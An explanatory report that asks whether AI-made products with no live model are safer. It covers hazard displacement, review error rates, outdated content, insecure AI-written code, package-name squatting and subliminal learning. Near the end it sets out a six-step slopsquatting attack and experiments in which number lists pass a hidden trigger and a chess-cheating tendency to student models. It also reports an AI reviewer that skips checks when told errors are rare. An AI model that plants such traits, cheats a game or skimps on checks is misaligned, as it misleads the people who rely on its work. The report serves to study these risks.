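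A recall doesn't repair the process that made the batch. Inspectors found serious breaches of sterile practice at the pharmacy, and Smith and colleagues estimate that each additional contaminated lot might have caused another 275 cases and 77 deaths. Similarly, an app maker that deletes one bad story but keeps the same prompts and tired editor should expect another among the holiday stories.

### Chlorine at water-treatment plants

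Many American water-treatment plants used to disinfect water with chlorine gas, and a large leak could have poisoned the surrounding neighbourhood. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *more than 550 utilities now using potentially safer chemicals* reports that at least 554 water and wastewater plants had switched to safer processes since 1999. The count comes from a 2010 survey by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy organisation, which estimated that the changes made about 40 million nearby residents safer.

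Many of the plants switched to bleach, which can't form a cloud of gas over a town as a ruptured chlorine tank can. But manufacturers make bleach from chlorine and sodium hydroxide, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Sodium Hypochlorite Supply Chain* (2023). The water plant no longer needs a tank of chlorine gas, but the bleach factory may need a bigger one. Greenpeace, which campaigned against bulk chlorine, warns that bleach makers often ship and store the gas in 90-ton rail cars and typically leave them unattended. The switch makes people near the water plant safer, but may not do the same for those near the bleach factory or the railway line.

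Whether the total risk rose or fell depends on details such as how much gas the factory stores and how many people live along the route. Some of the chlorine already travelled to the water plants before the switch, so the switch may have shortened some journeys as well as lengthening others.

Bleach makers can also remove the hazard at its new location. A background paper hosted by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists several that have adopted a process in which bulk chlorine gas never accumulates, even in transport. Many drinking-water plants make their own bleach on site, and some wastewater plants disinfect with ultraviolet light instead. Two water plants could therefore both truthfully say they had eliminated chlorine gas, even though one had moved the hazard to another town and the other had removed it. Distinguishing them would require knowing where their bleach came from.

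A water plant that buys bleach also depends on the bleach industry, and the water sector accounts for less than 10% of American bleach consumption. In 2022, the EPA rated the risk of a supply disruption as moderate to high because cuts in chlorine production had reduced the supply. Chlorine gas comes from the same industry, so this dependence isn't entirely new. But the EPA gives bleach a shelf life of one month, so a plant can't protect itself with a large stockpile.

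The National Research Council gives a similar example about storage. A factory that replaces a large tank of toxic chemical with a small one has less to leak. But if the small tank can't hold a full rail car's load, the chemical has to come by truck, and it takes roughly ten trucks to carry that load. The factory has leak detectors and staff who handle the chemical every day. If a truck crashes on the way there, the local emergency crew may not have the equipment they need or know much about the chemical.

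The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, treats a technology as "inherently safer" only in comparison with a different one, and only for specified hazards, a specified location and a specified group of people who could be affected. Even when a technology completely eliminates one hazard, others may increase, decrease or stay the same. By this standard, "safe because it has no live AI" is incomplete until the maker explains which hazard it means and what the product is safer than.

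### The forms of displacement

Hazards moved in four ways in these cases, and each has an equivalent in products without a live model.

| Form of displacement | Example | Equivalent in an AI-made product |
|---|---|---|
| To an earlier stage | Mixing moves from the ward to the factory | A model writes dangerous advice at build time, and the app stores it |
| Into another hazard | A standard potassium solution gives some heart patients too much fluid | A fixed answer suits most users but is wrong for the person asking |
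| To another supplier | The bleach factory stores the chlorine that the water plant used to store | Users who miss the chatbot go to another company's |
| From many small failures to one large one | Three bad lots reach 75 clinics | One bad story reaches every child with the app |

One change can cause several of these moves. The switch to bleach moved chlorine both to an earlier stage and to another company. That is worse than moving it to an earlier stage alone, because a company can inspect its own earlier stages but may have no right to inspect another company's.

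The second form includes what chemists call regrettable substitution, in which a replacement has an unexpected hazard of its own. When manufacturers phased out dichloromethane as a brake cleaner because of its environmental effects, they replaced it with n-hexane, which researchers later found damages nerves. The term also covers replacements that are safer for the customer but more dangerous for someone else. N-vinylformamide is safer to handle than acrylamide, a nerve poison, but factories need highly toxic hydrogen cyanide to make it.

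The potassium solutions weren't regrettable in the first sense, because the hospital's team looked for their faults and wrote them down. A company replacing a chatbot with stored answers could do the same in a few meetings by listing the new failures that stored answers could introduce, such as a reply that doesn't fit what the user has just said.

We can also guess in advance whether a hazard will move. Hendershot (2006), in testimony to the US Senate about safer chemical technology, pointed out that the property that makes a material hazardous may also make it useful. Petrol is dangerous because it burns easily, which is also why people put it in cars. Households, by contrast, wanted gas for its heat, so they lost nothing by switching to natural gas, which contains no carbon monoxide. Doctors, however, sometimes needed the strength and flexibility of concentrated potassium, so the hospital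 had to leave them a way to get it.

A live model is more like the potassium if people use the product for open conversation. They value its ability to respond to anything they say, but that ability also prevents the maker from checking its replies beforehand. The bedtime-story app can probably do without it, because a six-year-old who wants a dragon story can have one that an editor has already read. A companion chatbot would become a different product without it, and its users would still want someone to talk to.

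## What does generating all content before release eliminate?

Offline generation eliminates one hazard, unpredictable output, because the maker can read every item before any user does. The model can still write false or harmful content, which stays in the product until somebody finds it. Most of the safety benefit therefore depends on how well people check the content, and the evidence on that is not encouraging.

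The maker may release much of the content without anyone having read it, even though it was available to read. If the maker of the bedtime-story app releases 10,000 stories without reading them, the first child to open each story is its first reader, just as she would be with a live model.

The maker also has to store each item whole. Suppose an app fills each of a story's ten gaps with one of five stored phrases when the child opens it. That gives 5^10 versions, or about 9.8 million, and no editor will read them all. Phrases that are harmless separately can be harmful together, such as "she drank" and "the blue bottle under the sink". This app doesn't count as offline generation because the finished story didn't exist until the child opened it, even though a model wrote all the words before release.

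### The exposure arithmetic

Suppose a live model produces something harmful once in every 10,000 uses, and the failures are independent. In a million uses, we should expect 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 harmful exposures. The actual number will usually fall between 80 and 120, and the chance of zero is negligible.

Now suppose the maker uses the same model to generate a library of 10,000 items, and users open each item 100 times. That is also a million uses. At the same error rate, we should expect one bad item, and users will open it 100 times. The expected number of exposures is the same as before, so storing the output doesn't reduce the average harm.

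Generating the library in advance changes how the harm is spread. The chance that the library contains no bad items, and so hurts nobody, is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. There is another 37% chance of exactly one bad item and a 26% chance of two or more, which would reach at least 200 people. This is the same common-cause failure as the contaminated steroid vials.

A smaller library makes the possible outcomes more extreme, though the average number of children who get a bad story is still 100. With 300 stories, there is about a 97% chance that none is bad. But each story accounts for about 3,300 of the million uses, so a single bad one would reach about 3,300 children.

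The library does better than the live model once the maker reviews items before release and can recall bad ones afterwards. The table assumes the review catches 90% of bad items and a recall removes a bad item after 20 views.

| Design, over a million uses | Expected bad items released | People who see each one | Expected harmful exposures | Chance that nobody sees a bad item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
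| Live model | Not applicable | 1 per bad reply | 100 | Practically zero |
| Library, no checks | 1 | 100 | 100 | 37% |
| Library with recall | 1 | 20 | 20 | 37% |
| Library with review | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Library with both | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 90% |

Together, review and recall reduce the expected harm fiftyfold. A filter that blocked 90% of a live model's bad replies would also reduce exposures to 10, so review isn't unique to stored content, but stored content takes far less work to review. At five minutes an item, one person could read the library in about 830 hours. Reading a million live replies would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work, and each reply would reach its user five minutes late.

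Generating content before release reduces the number of checks only when many people use the same item. If a model writes a different story for every child overnight, a million stories need a million checks, although there is a night to do them before the children read the stories.

The recall is also less automatic than the table suggests. We would get a recall after about 20 views if one viewer in 20 complained and the maker deleted the item immediately. If only one in 100 complains, an average of 63 people will see the item, and more than a third of the time nobody will complain in all 100 views. Users will probably report an obscene picture quickly. But a six-year-old won't report that a story makes jumping out of windows look safe, and someone reading a health leaflet to learn about a medicine can't easily tell that the dose is wrong.

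### Error rates in real generated content

Published error rates for generated material are much higher than one in 10,000, a rate that makes the arithmetic easy. Exam questions are a useful example because question banks are stored content that thousands of students may use.

Experts checking questions for an emergency medicine exam found factual errors in 6% of the AI-written ones and 4% of the human-written ones, according to *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, published in 2025. General flaws in how the questions were written were about as common in both groups, at 37% and 35%. In a bank of 10,000 AI-written questions, a 6% error rate means 600 wrong questions, and a review that caught 90% of them would leave 60. If people wrote the questions, about 400 would be wrong before review, so a maker who leaves AI out still has to check them.

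Older models did worse. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, a systematic review from January 2026, reports a pooled figure of 73% correct for ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard, but the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

AI-written exam questions that experts have edited can look as good as real exam questions. In *Can students identify AI?*, a 2026 study at a German medical school, edited AI questions didn't differ from national exam questions in difficulty, in how students spread their choices over the wrong answers, or in how well students thought the questions fitted the curriculum. None of those measures directly tests whether the answer marked as correct is true, and the answers may be the weaker part. *Artificial Professionalism* (2026) cites an evaluation in which a blinded panel rated AI-written questions higher than human ones for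 correct information, but consistently rated AI-written answers below those of clinicians.

Errors in health messages can be more dangerous. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if a doctor sent them unedited. Current models are much better than GPT-4, so this isn't an estimate of what a maker would get today. The result still shows why hospitals have a doctor check the drafts, which makes hospitals a good place to find out how well such checks work.

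### How well people check machine drafts

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics a simulated inbox with 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a misspelled medicine name
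- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that didn't recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 doctors would catch the errors in four faulty AI-written drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error. On average, doctors missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

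If reviewers of the 10,000-item library caught only a third of the bad items, the expected number of exposures would fall from 100 to 67 rather than to 10. With the recall, the number would be about 13.

This was a small simulation with no real patients at risk and no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies. Doctors also seem more selective with real inboxes. In the hospital pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 12% of the drafts in one pilot and 20% in another. Ignoring a draft avoids its errors, but it doesn't show that the clinician noticed any. An editor whose job is to approve 300 stories can't avoid errors by ignoring most of them.

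A wrong suggestion can also make experts worse at a job they normally do well. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing ratings they believed came from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the supposed AI rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Hiring a senior editor would presumably help, but she would still be judging a finished, fluent text instead of forming her own view first.

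Reviewers may also skip parts of the text. In a 2026 survey, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, healthcare professionals who used AI for documentation verified about 70% of the drafted content on average. If mistakes are spread evenly through the text, someone who reads 70% of it can't catch more than 70% of them. The survey doesn't show whether respondents skipped the rest out of carelessness or because they knew which parts needed checking. They checked more if they trusted the AI less or had seen it make mistakes.

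Some evidence is much better than this. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review of notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, an 88% reduction and almost exactly what the table assumes. But errors were very common in those notes, so the reviewers had every reason to expect them, whereas the library has one bad item in 10,000.

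### Why rare mistakes are easy to miss

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rarely there. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, luggage scans and mammograms. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to it too.

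Very rare targets are even harder to find. Mitroff and Biggs used data from a phone game in which players inspect X-rays of luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, or in fewer than about one bag in 670. The bad item in the library is about 15 times rarer than one in 670. However, people playing a phone game have less reason to concentrate than an editor does, and these players had 78 kinds of item to remember.

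The likely reason is that people become more willing to answer "nothing there". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't clearly change. So an editor who easily recognises dangerous stories in training could still approve one after reading thousands of good ones.

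Caruso and colleagues also found signs that the published effect is too large. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen if journals prefer dramatic results. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after each image whether they were right. Reviewers of stored content rarely get such feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker.

Haste may be part of the problem. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many misses go away if people can correct an answer they have just given, as an editor usually can. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention instead, which being able to correct an answer won't fix.

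All of these experiments involve looking at pictures. Reading a story to judge whether it could hurt a child is a different task, so the percentages may not carry over. Reviewers probably have the same problem when reading, though, since boredom and low expectations affect readers too.

AI reviewers can also check less when they are told that errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a model check AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against companies' financial filings. When the model was given the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When its instructions said errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A maker who tells an AI reviewer that the drafts are almost always fine may therefore release errors the reviewer would otherwise have caught.

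### Ways to make review better

The simplest improvement is to give the editor more time. Lijo borrows a formula from wartime search theory, in which the chance of finding a mistake within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one, five minutes in his example. If that applied to the bedtime stories, the editor's five minutes per story would catch 63% of the bad ones. Catching 90% would take about 11.5 minutes per story, or 58 hours for all 300 instead of 25, and each additional percentage point would take longer than the last.

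Under the same model, checking saves time overall only if the error rate is higher than κ/(c − R), where κ is the time needed to check an item, c is the harm from a missed mistake, and R is the time needed to fix a mistake the reviewer finds, all in minutes. If one item in 10,000 is bad and a check takes five minutes, the harm from a missed mistake would have to exceed the repair time by 50,000 minutes, or about 830 hours. All of that harm would have to fall on one person if the item were a live reply, but a stored item seen by 100 people would only have to cause each of them about eight hours of trouble. Minutes are an awkward measure of harms such as injuries, but the comparison still holds. Careful review is therefore easier to justify for a shared library than for live replies.

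A second reader helps if the two readers miss different things. If each reader misses two-thirds of the bad items, as the doctors did, and their misses are independent, two readers together miss 44%. Catching 90% would take six such readers. In practice their misses probably aren't independent. *Errors in visual search* (2024) found that people miss clearly visible targets more or less at random, but tend to miss the same hard-to-see ones repeatedly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an American appeal in which invented court cases had got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, whose order relied on them. Each may have assumed that somebody else had looked the cases up.

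A maker could also hide known bad stories among the real ones. Airport security does this by projecting fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students searching for a letter T among Ls. Adding trials with known targets made the students better at finding the real ones, without more false alarms. They improved mainly on targets that resembled the planted ones. An editor who practices on planted stories about knives may therefore get no better at noticing a wrong medicine dose.

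Planted stories also make it possible to measure how well the editor catches bad items. A maker who claims that its review catches 90% of them could plant 50 and count how many the editor finds. Before release, the maker must remove any the editor missed.

Becker and colleagues also list methods that failed to reduce the rare-target effect in earlier experiments, including filming people while they searched and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. An earlier study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), found that planting cases worked no better than having a second person screen the images.

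AI reviewers don't get bored in the ordinary sense, and several of them can read everything. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He didn't count false alarms, so it isn't clear how many good passages the systems flagged.

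Omissions are a problem for other AI reviewers too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, asked AI judges to score medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. When a note contained something false, the judges scored it lower than a correct version 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's setup. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Human reviewers don't seem to have this particular weakness. According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they didn't catch either very often.

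The AI judges did better when they first listed the facts established in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the good ones. In a library of 10,000 items, it would wrongly flag about 270, and an editor would need 22 hours to reread them. That is manageable, but 25% is still far below 90%. For a safety leaflet, the maker could write its own list of what the text must include, such as when to call an ambulance, and check every version against it.

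Even with these improvements, human review remains an administrative control that the maker has to repeat for every update, perhaps under pressure to publish the holiday stories by December. Offline generation therefore moves false and harmful content to build time, where review can reduce it. A maker that advertises its content as reviewed should be able to say what share of planted errors its reviewers catch.

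### Content that goes out of date

Review before release cannot catch content that becomes false afterwards. A leaflet about vaccines can be wrong a month after an expert approved it, though a story about a dragon may be fine for decades.

Outdated items could easily become a bigger problem than the model's original mistakes. If 1% of the 10,000 items go out of date each year, the library will have about 100 outdated items after one year, compared with the one bad item we expected at release. That number grows every year that nobody updates the library.

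Items will also go out of date in groups. When health authorities change their advice on a vaccine, every leaflet that repeats the old advice becomes wrong on the same day. This makes the harm more sudden but the outdated leaflets easier to find. If the maker has recorded which advice each leaflet relies on, it can withdraw all the outdated ones within hours. Otherwise, somebody has to search the whole library.

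Reviewers often miss advice that is already outdated at the time of review. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the old vaccination guidance in the simulated inbox. *AI-generated multiple-choice questions in health science education* (2025) lists outdated treatment recommendations among the errors that are hard to detect in AI-written questions.

A live model can also be out of date, because its training data ends on some date. But its maker can connect it to a current source, or change one instruction and affect every later reply. With stored content, the maker has to correct each item and get the new version to everyone who has the old one. This is hardest for the toy, because its stories are on a fixed memory chip.

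AI can help with maintenance if the maker asks it to look for problems. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, a 2026 case study, used two models in sequence to audit cancer treatment guidelines. The models found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document and flagged inconsistencies in the content that human reviewers had missed, including invalid scoring formulas. When the researchers asked models to write updates without telling them to check for errors, the models tended to copy old mistakes into the new text, including an invalid clinical trial number, so updating a library this way can leave its errors in place.

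Removing the live model does not reduce the hazard of outdated content. It may increase that hazard for material about health, law or product safety unless the maker commits to regular updates.

### AI-made videos for infants

Videos for very young children show what happens when people generate content offline and hardly anyone checks it. *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on coverage by El País, CBC and the Guardian, describes a road-safety cartoon in which two children cross a street and one of them turns into a balloon and floats away. In a ten-second clip, a wolf cub hatches from an egg, followed by a tiger cub and a baby goat. Such videos have had hundreds of thousands of views, and some more than a million.

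No model generates anything while the child watches. Every frame existed before the upload, so these videos satisfy the definition of offline generation as fully as a printed book does. (The platform around them is different, because its recommendation system picks the next video while the child is watching. This is like the version of the story app in which a model chooses the next stored story.)

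Anyone who watched the ten-second clip once would notice a goat coming out of an egg, so rare-target effects and clever omissions do little to explain why such mistakes are released. The problem is that the makers have little reason to look for them. One account that makes road-safety videos for children opened in April 2025 and had uploaded more than 4,000 videos, or about ten a day, by the time of the report in May 2026. Some makers try out different covers and characters and keep the ones that get the most views, which selects for attention instead of accuracy.

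The audiences are also far larger than in the library example. 张 cites research by Kapwing, a video-editing company, which identified 278 popular channels that publish only low-quality AI videos. The channels had a total of 63 billion views, though not all of the channels were aimed at children. If a video with a million views teaches something dangerous about crossing the road, recalling it after 20 views would have prevented almost all of the exposure. But a toddler can't report a video, and her parents may not be watching. Many of the videos also aren't labeled as AI-made.

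It is less certain how much harm the videos do. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a US children's advocacy group, argues that preschoolers are still learning how balls roll and where animals come from, and may believe the videos' false versions. This is plausible, but it is expert opinion rather than a measurement of what children learned from the videos. The road-safety videos are probably the most worrying, because a child who copies them could get hit by a car.

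The Canadian Paediatric Society's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) advises parents to keep children under five away from AI toys and AI videos. It warns that a video may look suitable at first and then quickly change to show something untrue or unsafe. The advice makes no exception for content that was fully generated before the child saw it.

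## What hazards remain in code and data that a model produced before release?

Code and training data can do harm that nobody sees by looking at them, unlike a bedtime story, which can hurt a child only through words that an editor can read first. A program that does its job may still give a stranger access to its database, and a harmless-looking list of numbers can change the behaviour of a model trained on it.

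Suppose a model writes the story app's stories and also its software, including the menus, the parents' accounts and the server that stores each child's reading history. The finished app makes no model calls.

### What ends when the app ships

Unlike a live model, which can answer the same question differently on two days, a finished program gives the same result for the same input unless its settings, its random choices or the software around it change. What a tester learns before release therefore mostly stays true afterwards.

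Prompt injection into the running product also ends, because the product has no model to follow a hidden instruction. Older injection attacks remain possible. In command injection, for example, a program doesn't handle a user's text safely, and the computer runs part of it as a command.

The app no longer sends children's words to an AI company, but it can still send their reading history to the maker's server, where a mistake in the code may expose it. A programmer who pastes customer records into a coding assistant to track down a bug also sends them to an AI company.

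### Security flaws in AI-written code

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six leading coding agents write code without security flaws, which are mistakes that an attacker can use. The researchers collected 150 flaws from real software, removed the faulty code from each project, and had the agents write a replacement from a description that said what the code should do but never mentioned security. Each agent did this at three sizes (a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project), for a total of 450 tasks. The researchers then ran two sets of hidden tests, one to check whether the code worked and one that attacked it.

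The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the attacks in only 25.1%, and the other five managed 16.4% to 24.7%. (Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes one of the six models, but that model finished in the middle.)

In one task, an agent had to write a feature that imports data from an uploaded archive. It wrote 207 lines of code, tested them, and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 functional tests, but all four attacks on it succeeded. The agent had used the default version of a standard tool for reading files, which creates whatever kinds of object the file specifies. Two other agents used the safe version, but somebody trying out the feature would have noticed no difference.

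The researchers deliberately favoured difficult cases, so the 25.1% isn't the rate for ordinary code. Every task comes from a place where the original code had a flaw, which means the original code would have scored zero. The agents also sometimes reproduced the original project from memory, including its flaw, which is less likely for a new app that has no famous original.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) and *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarise earlier measurements, which vary widely, as do more recent ones. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave 500 prompts to each of seven models, most of them older. BaxBench, an earlier benchmark, tested complete server programs by attacking them.

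| Who measured | What code | Share with a security flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues (2021) | 1,689 programs by GitHub Copilot, in 89 risky situations | About 40% |
| Fu and colleagues | Copilot's code in public projects | 29.5% of Python snippets, 24.2% of JavaScript snippets |
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,703 files in public projects attributed to AI tools | 12.1% of files |
| BaxBench | Server programs that worked | About half |
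| *Broken by Default* | 3,500 answers from seven models | 55.8% on average |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol's working code, where a real flaw once was | About 72% |

The rates don't show that newer models are getting worse, because the studies used different code and different ways of finding flaws. The lowest rate comes from everyday files, many of which presumably do nothing risky. But tests set at the sites of old flaws give similar results. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SecureVibeBench, which used 105 tasks based on real flaws in 41 open-source projects. The best combination of agent and model wrote correct and secure code 23.8% of the time.

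There is less evidence on whether people would do better. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes an experiment that put an early Copilot in situations where human programmers had once introduced a flaw. Copilot repeated the flaw more often than it wrote the fix, though less consistently than a human programmer would. In another experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Similarly, the doctors who checked AI drafts missed most of the errors and still trusted the drafts.

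### The flaws that matter most to a story app

Wu and colleagues found that the agents' success depended heavily on the type of flaw. The agents did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts produced code that both worked and was secure. Preventing these errors mostly takes checks that a careful programmer writes anyway. The agents did worst when the protection depended on an unstated policy, such as who may see which data. For flaws that expose information, 0.7% of attempts succeeded (one in 144).

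The app's server code may expose one family's data to another. A parent should be able to see only her own child's reading history, but a request for "a page that shows reading history" doesn't include this restriction. The page will look right to every parent who opens it, even if she could see another family's reading history by changing a number in the address.

Asking for secure code helps. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence telling the agents to avoid plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and its code worked almost as often. Two other models improved by 16 or 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by only one. Scores for flaws that expose information stayed among the lowest, presumably because a general reminder doesn't specify which data are private; the maker has to write that down.

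A second model may also help. At least one of the six agents wrote secure, working code in 44% of the tasks, and the agents often succeeded on different ones. But 44% is an upper limit, because reaching it requires knowing which agent got each task right. A mathematical proof can verify some properties of a program better than any reviewer.

Removing the live model does not reduce the hazard of faulty code, because a chatbot toy also needs code for its menus, accounts and server. The hazard can grow if the maker replaces the live model with a lot of new code that does the same job. Reducing what an attacker can reach helps more. An app with no accounts and no server has no reading histories to expose, however badly a model wrote it. The offline toy with its stories on a memory chip is safer still in this respect.

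### Packages that don't exist

Programmers usually rely on ready-made code, called packages, which they download from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes code, it also names the packages that the code needs, and sometimes it names one that does not exist.

Usually an invented package causes only an error message when the programmer tries to install it. It becomes dangerous if somebody has created a package with that name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sets out the attack:

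1. An attacker asks one or more models for code and notes which packages in the answers don't exist.
2. The attacker puts malicious code in a package and registers it under one of those names. This is free, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.
3. A programmer asks the same model, or a similar one, for code.
4. The model's answer includes the invented name.
5. The programmer's installation tool finds the name in the registry and downloads the attacker's package.
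6. The malicious code runs on the programmer's computer.

Researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker never has to contact the programmer or tamper with the model.

The attack depends on models inventing the same package name repeatedly, which they often do. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker can easily find out which names recur every time.

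In the same study, 16 models generated 576,000 pieces of code. The code contained 2.23 million references to packages, and 19.7% of them were to packages that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and the models invented 205,474 different package names.

Churilov repeated the test with the same prompts on five models from 2025 and 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, so the best new model did about as well as the best one in the earlier study. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the commercial ones. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a malicious package published under one of those names could affect customers of several AI companies.

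Attackers don't seem to be exploiting invented names on a large scale yet. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months, which made it possible to check whether anyone used it. Of the 2,282 invented names in the study, 25 were in the registries by November 2026, and published names were no more likely to be there than unpublished ones. One of the 25 had contained malware. The study was too small to rule out that publication had a modest effect, and some of the people registering names may have been researchers trying to keep them from attackers.

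If 4% of mentions are invented and 1% of invented names get registered within six months, roughly one mention in 2,500 points to a package registered under an invented name. That figure is crude, because an attacker would choose the names that models repeat most often. It also leaves out names previously used for malware. Churilov found at least 23 that the models still suggested even though the registries had already removed the malware.

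Checking that a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has published one under the name a model invented. A programmer also needs to check who published the package, how old it is and how many people use it, which is easier with a complete list of the product's components. But models can make a fake package sound well established. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports that when 17 models were asked for help with a package that didn't exist, 16 responded as if it did. One answer included installation instructions, settings and a security tip. A model attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft.

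Retrieval, which gives a model relevant reference material along with the question, reduces the number of packages it invents but doesn't eliminate them. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieval cut the average rate of invented Python packages across eight models from 24.7% to 11.5%. Some of those models were tiny, so current coding agents probably invent packages much less often even without retrieval.

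For the story app, this hazard arises during the build. The malicious code runs first on the programmer's computer, where it might steal passwords, and it reaches families only if the programmer ships it in the app. After release, the app can't pick up another invented package until its next update.

### Training data that carries hidden traits

A dataset is another product that can contain AI-made material but no live model. A company might use a model to write 10,000 questions and answers, check them all, and sell them to other companies for training their own models. Experiments on subliminal learning show that removing everything harmful from the dataset may not be enough to make it safe.

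In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's simple design.

1. The researchers take a model and tell it that it loves owls. This copy is the teacher.
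2. They give the teacher a few numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and ask it to continue the list.
3. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the lists that are left. Nobody tells the student about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "owl". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model.

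The strength of the effect depends on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change the whole model, and 87% of the time when training could change only a very small add-on called a low-rank adapter. The effect was stronger with the adapter even though engineers might expect adapters to be safer because they change the model less. Adapters are also popular because they take less compute to train. Penalties that keep a student close to its starting point strengthened the effect too.

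*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* now looks wrong to attribute subliminal learning entirely to LoRA, one kind of adapter. Feng and colleagues found that training the whole model can also transmit the trait, but needs vastly more data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got the effect without adapters in a small model.

A fondness for cats is harmless, so it matters more what else can get through. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a skill, a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat.

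| Teacher's trait | What the student trained on | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | 11,000 answers to unrelated requests | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 90,000 number lists | French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names | 0.0% with men's names |
| Cheats at chess by tampering with the game | 100,000 number lists | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

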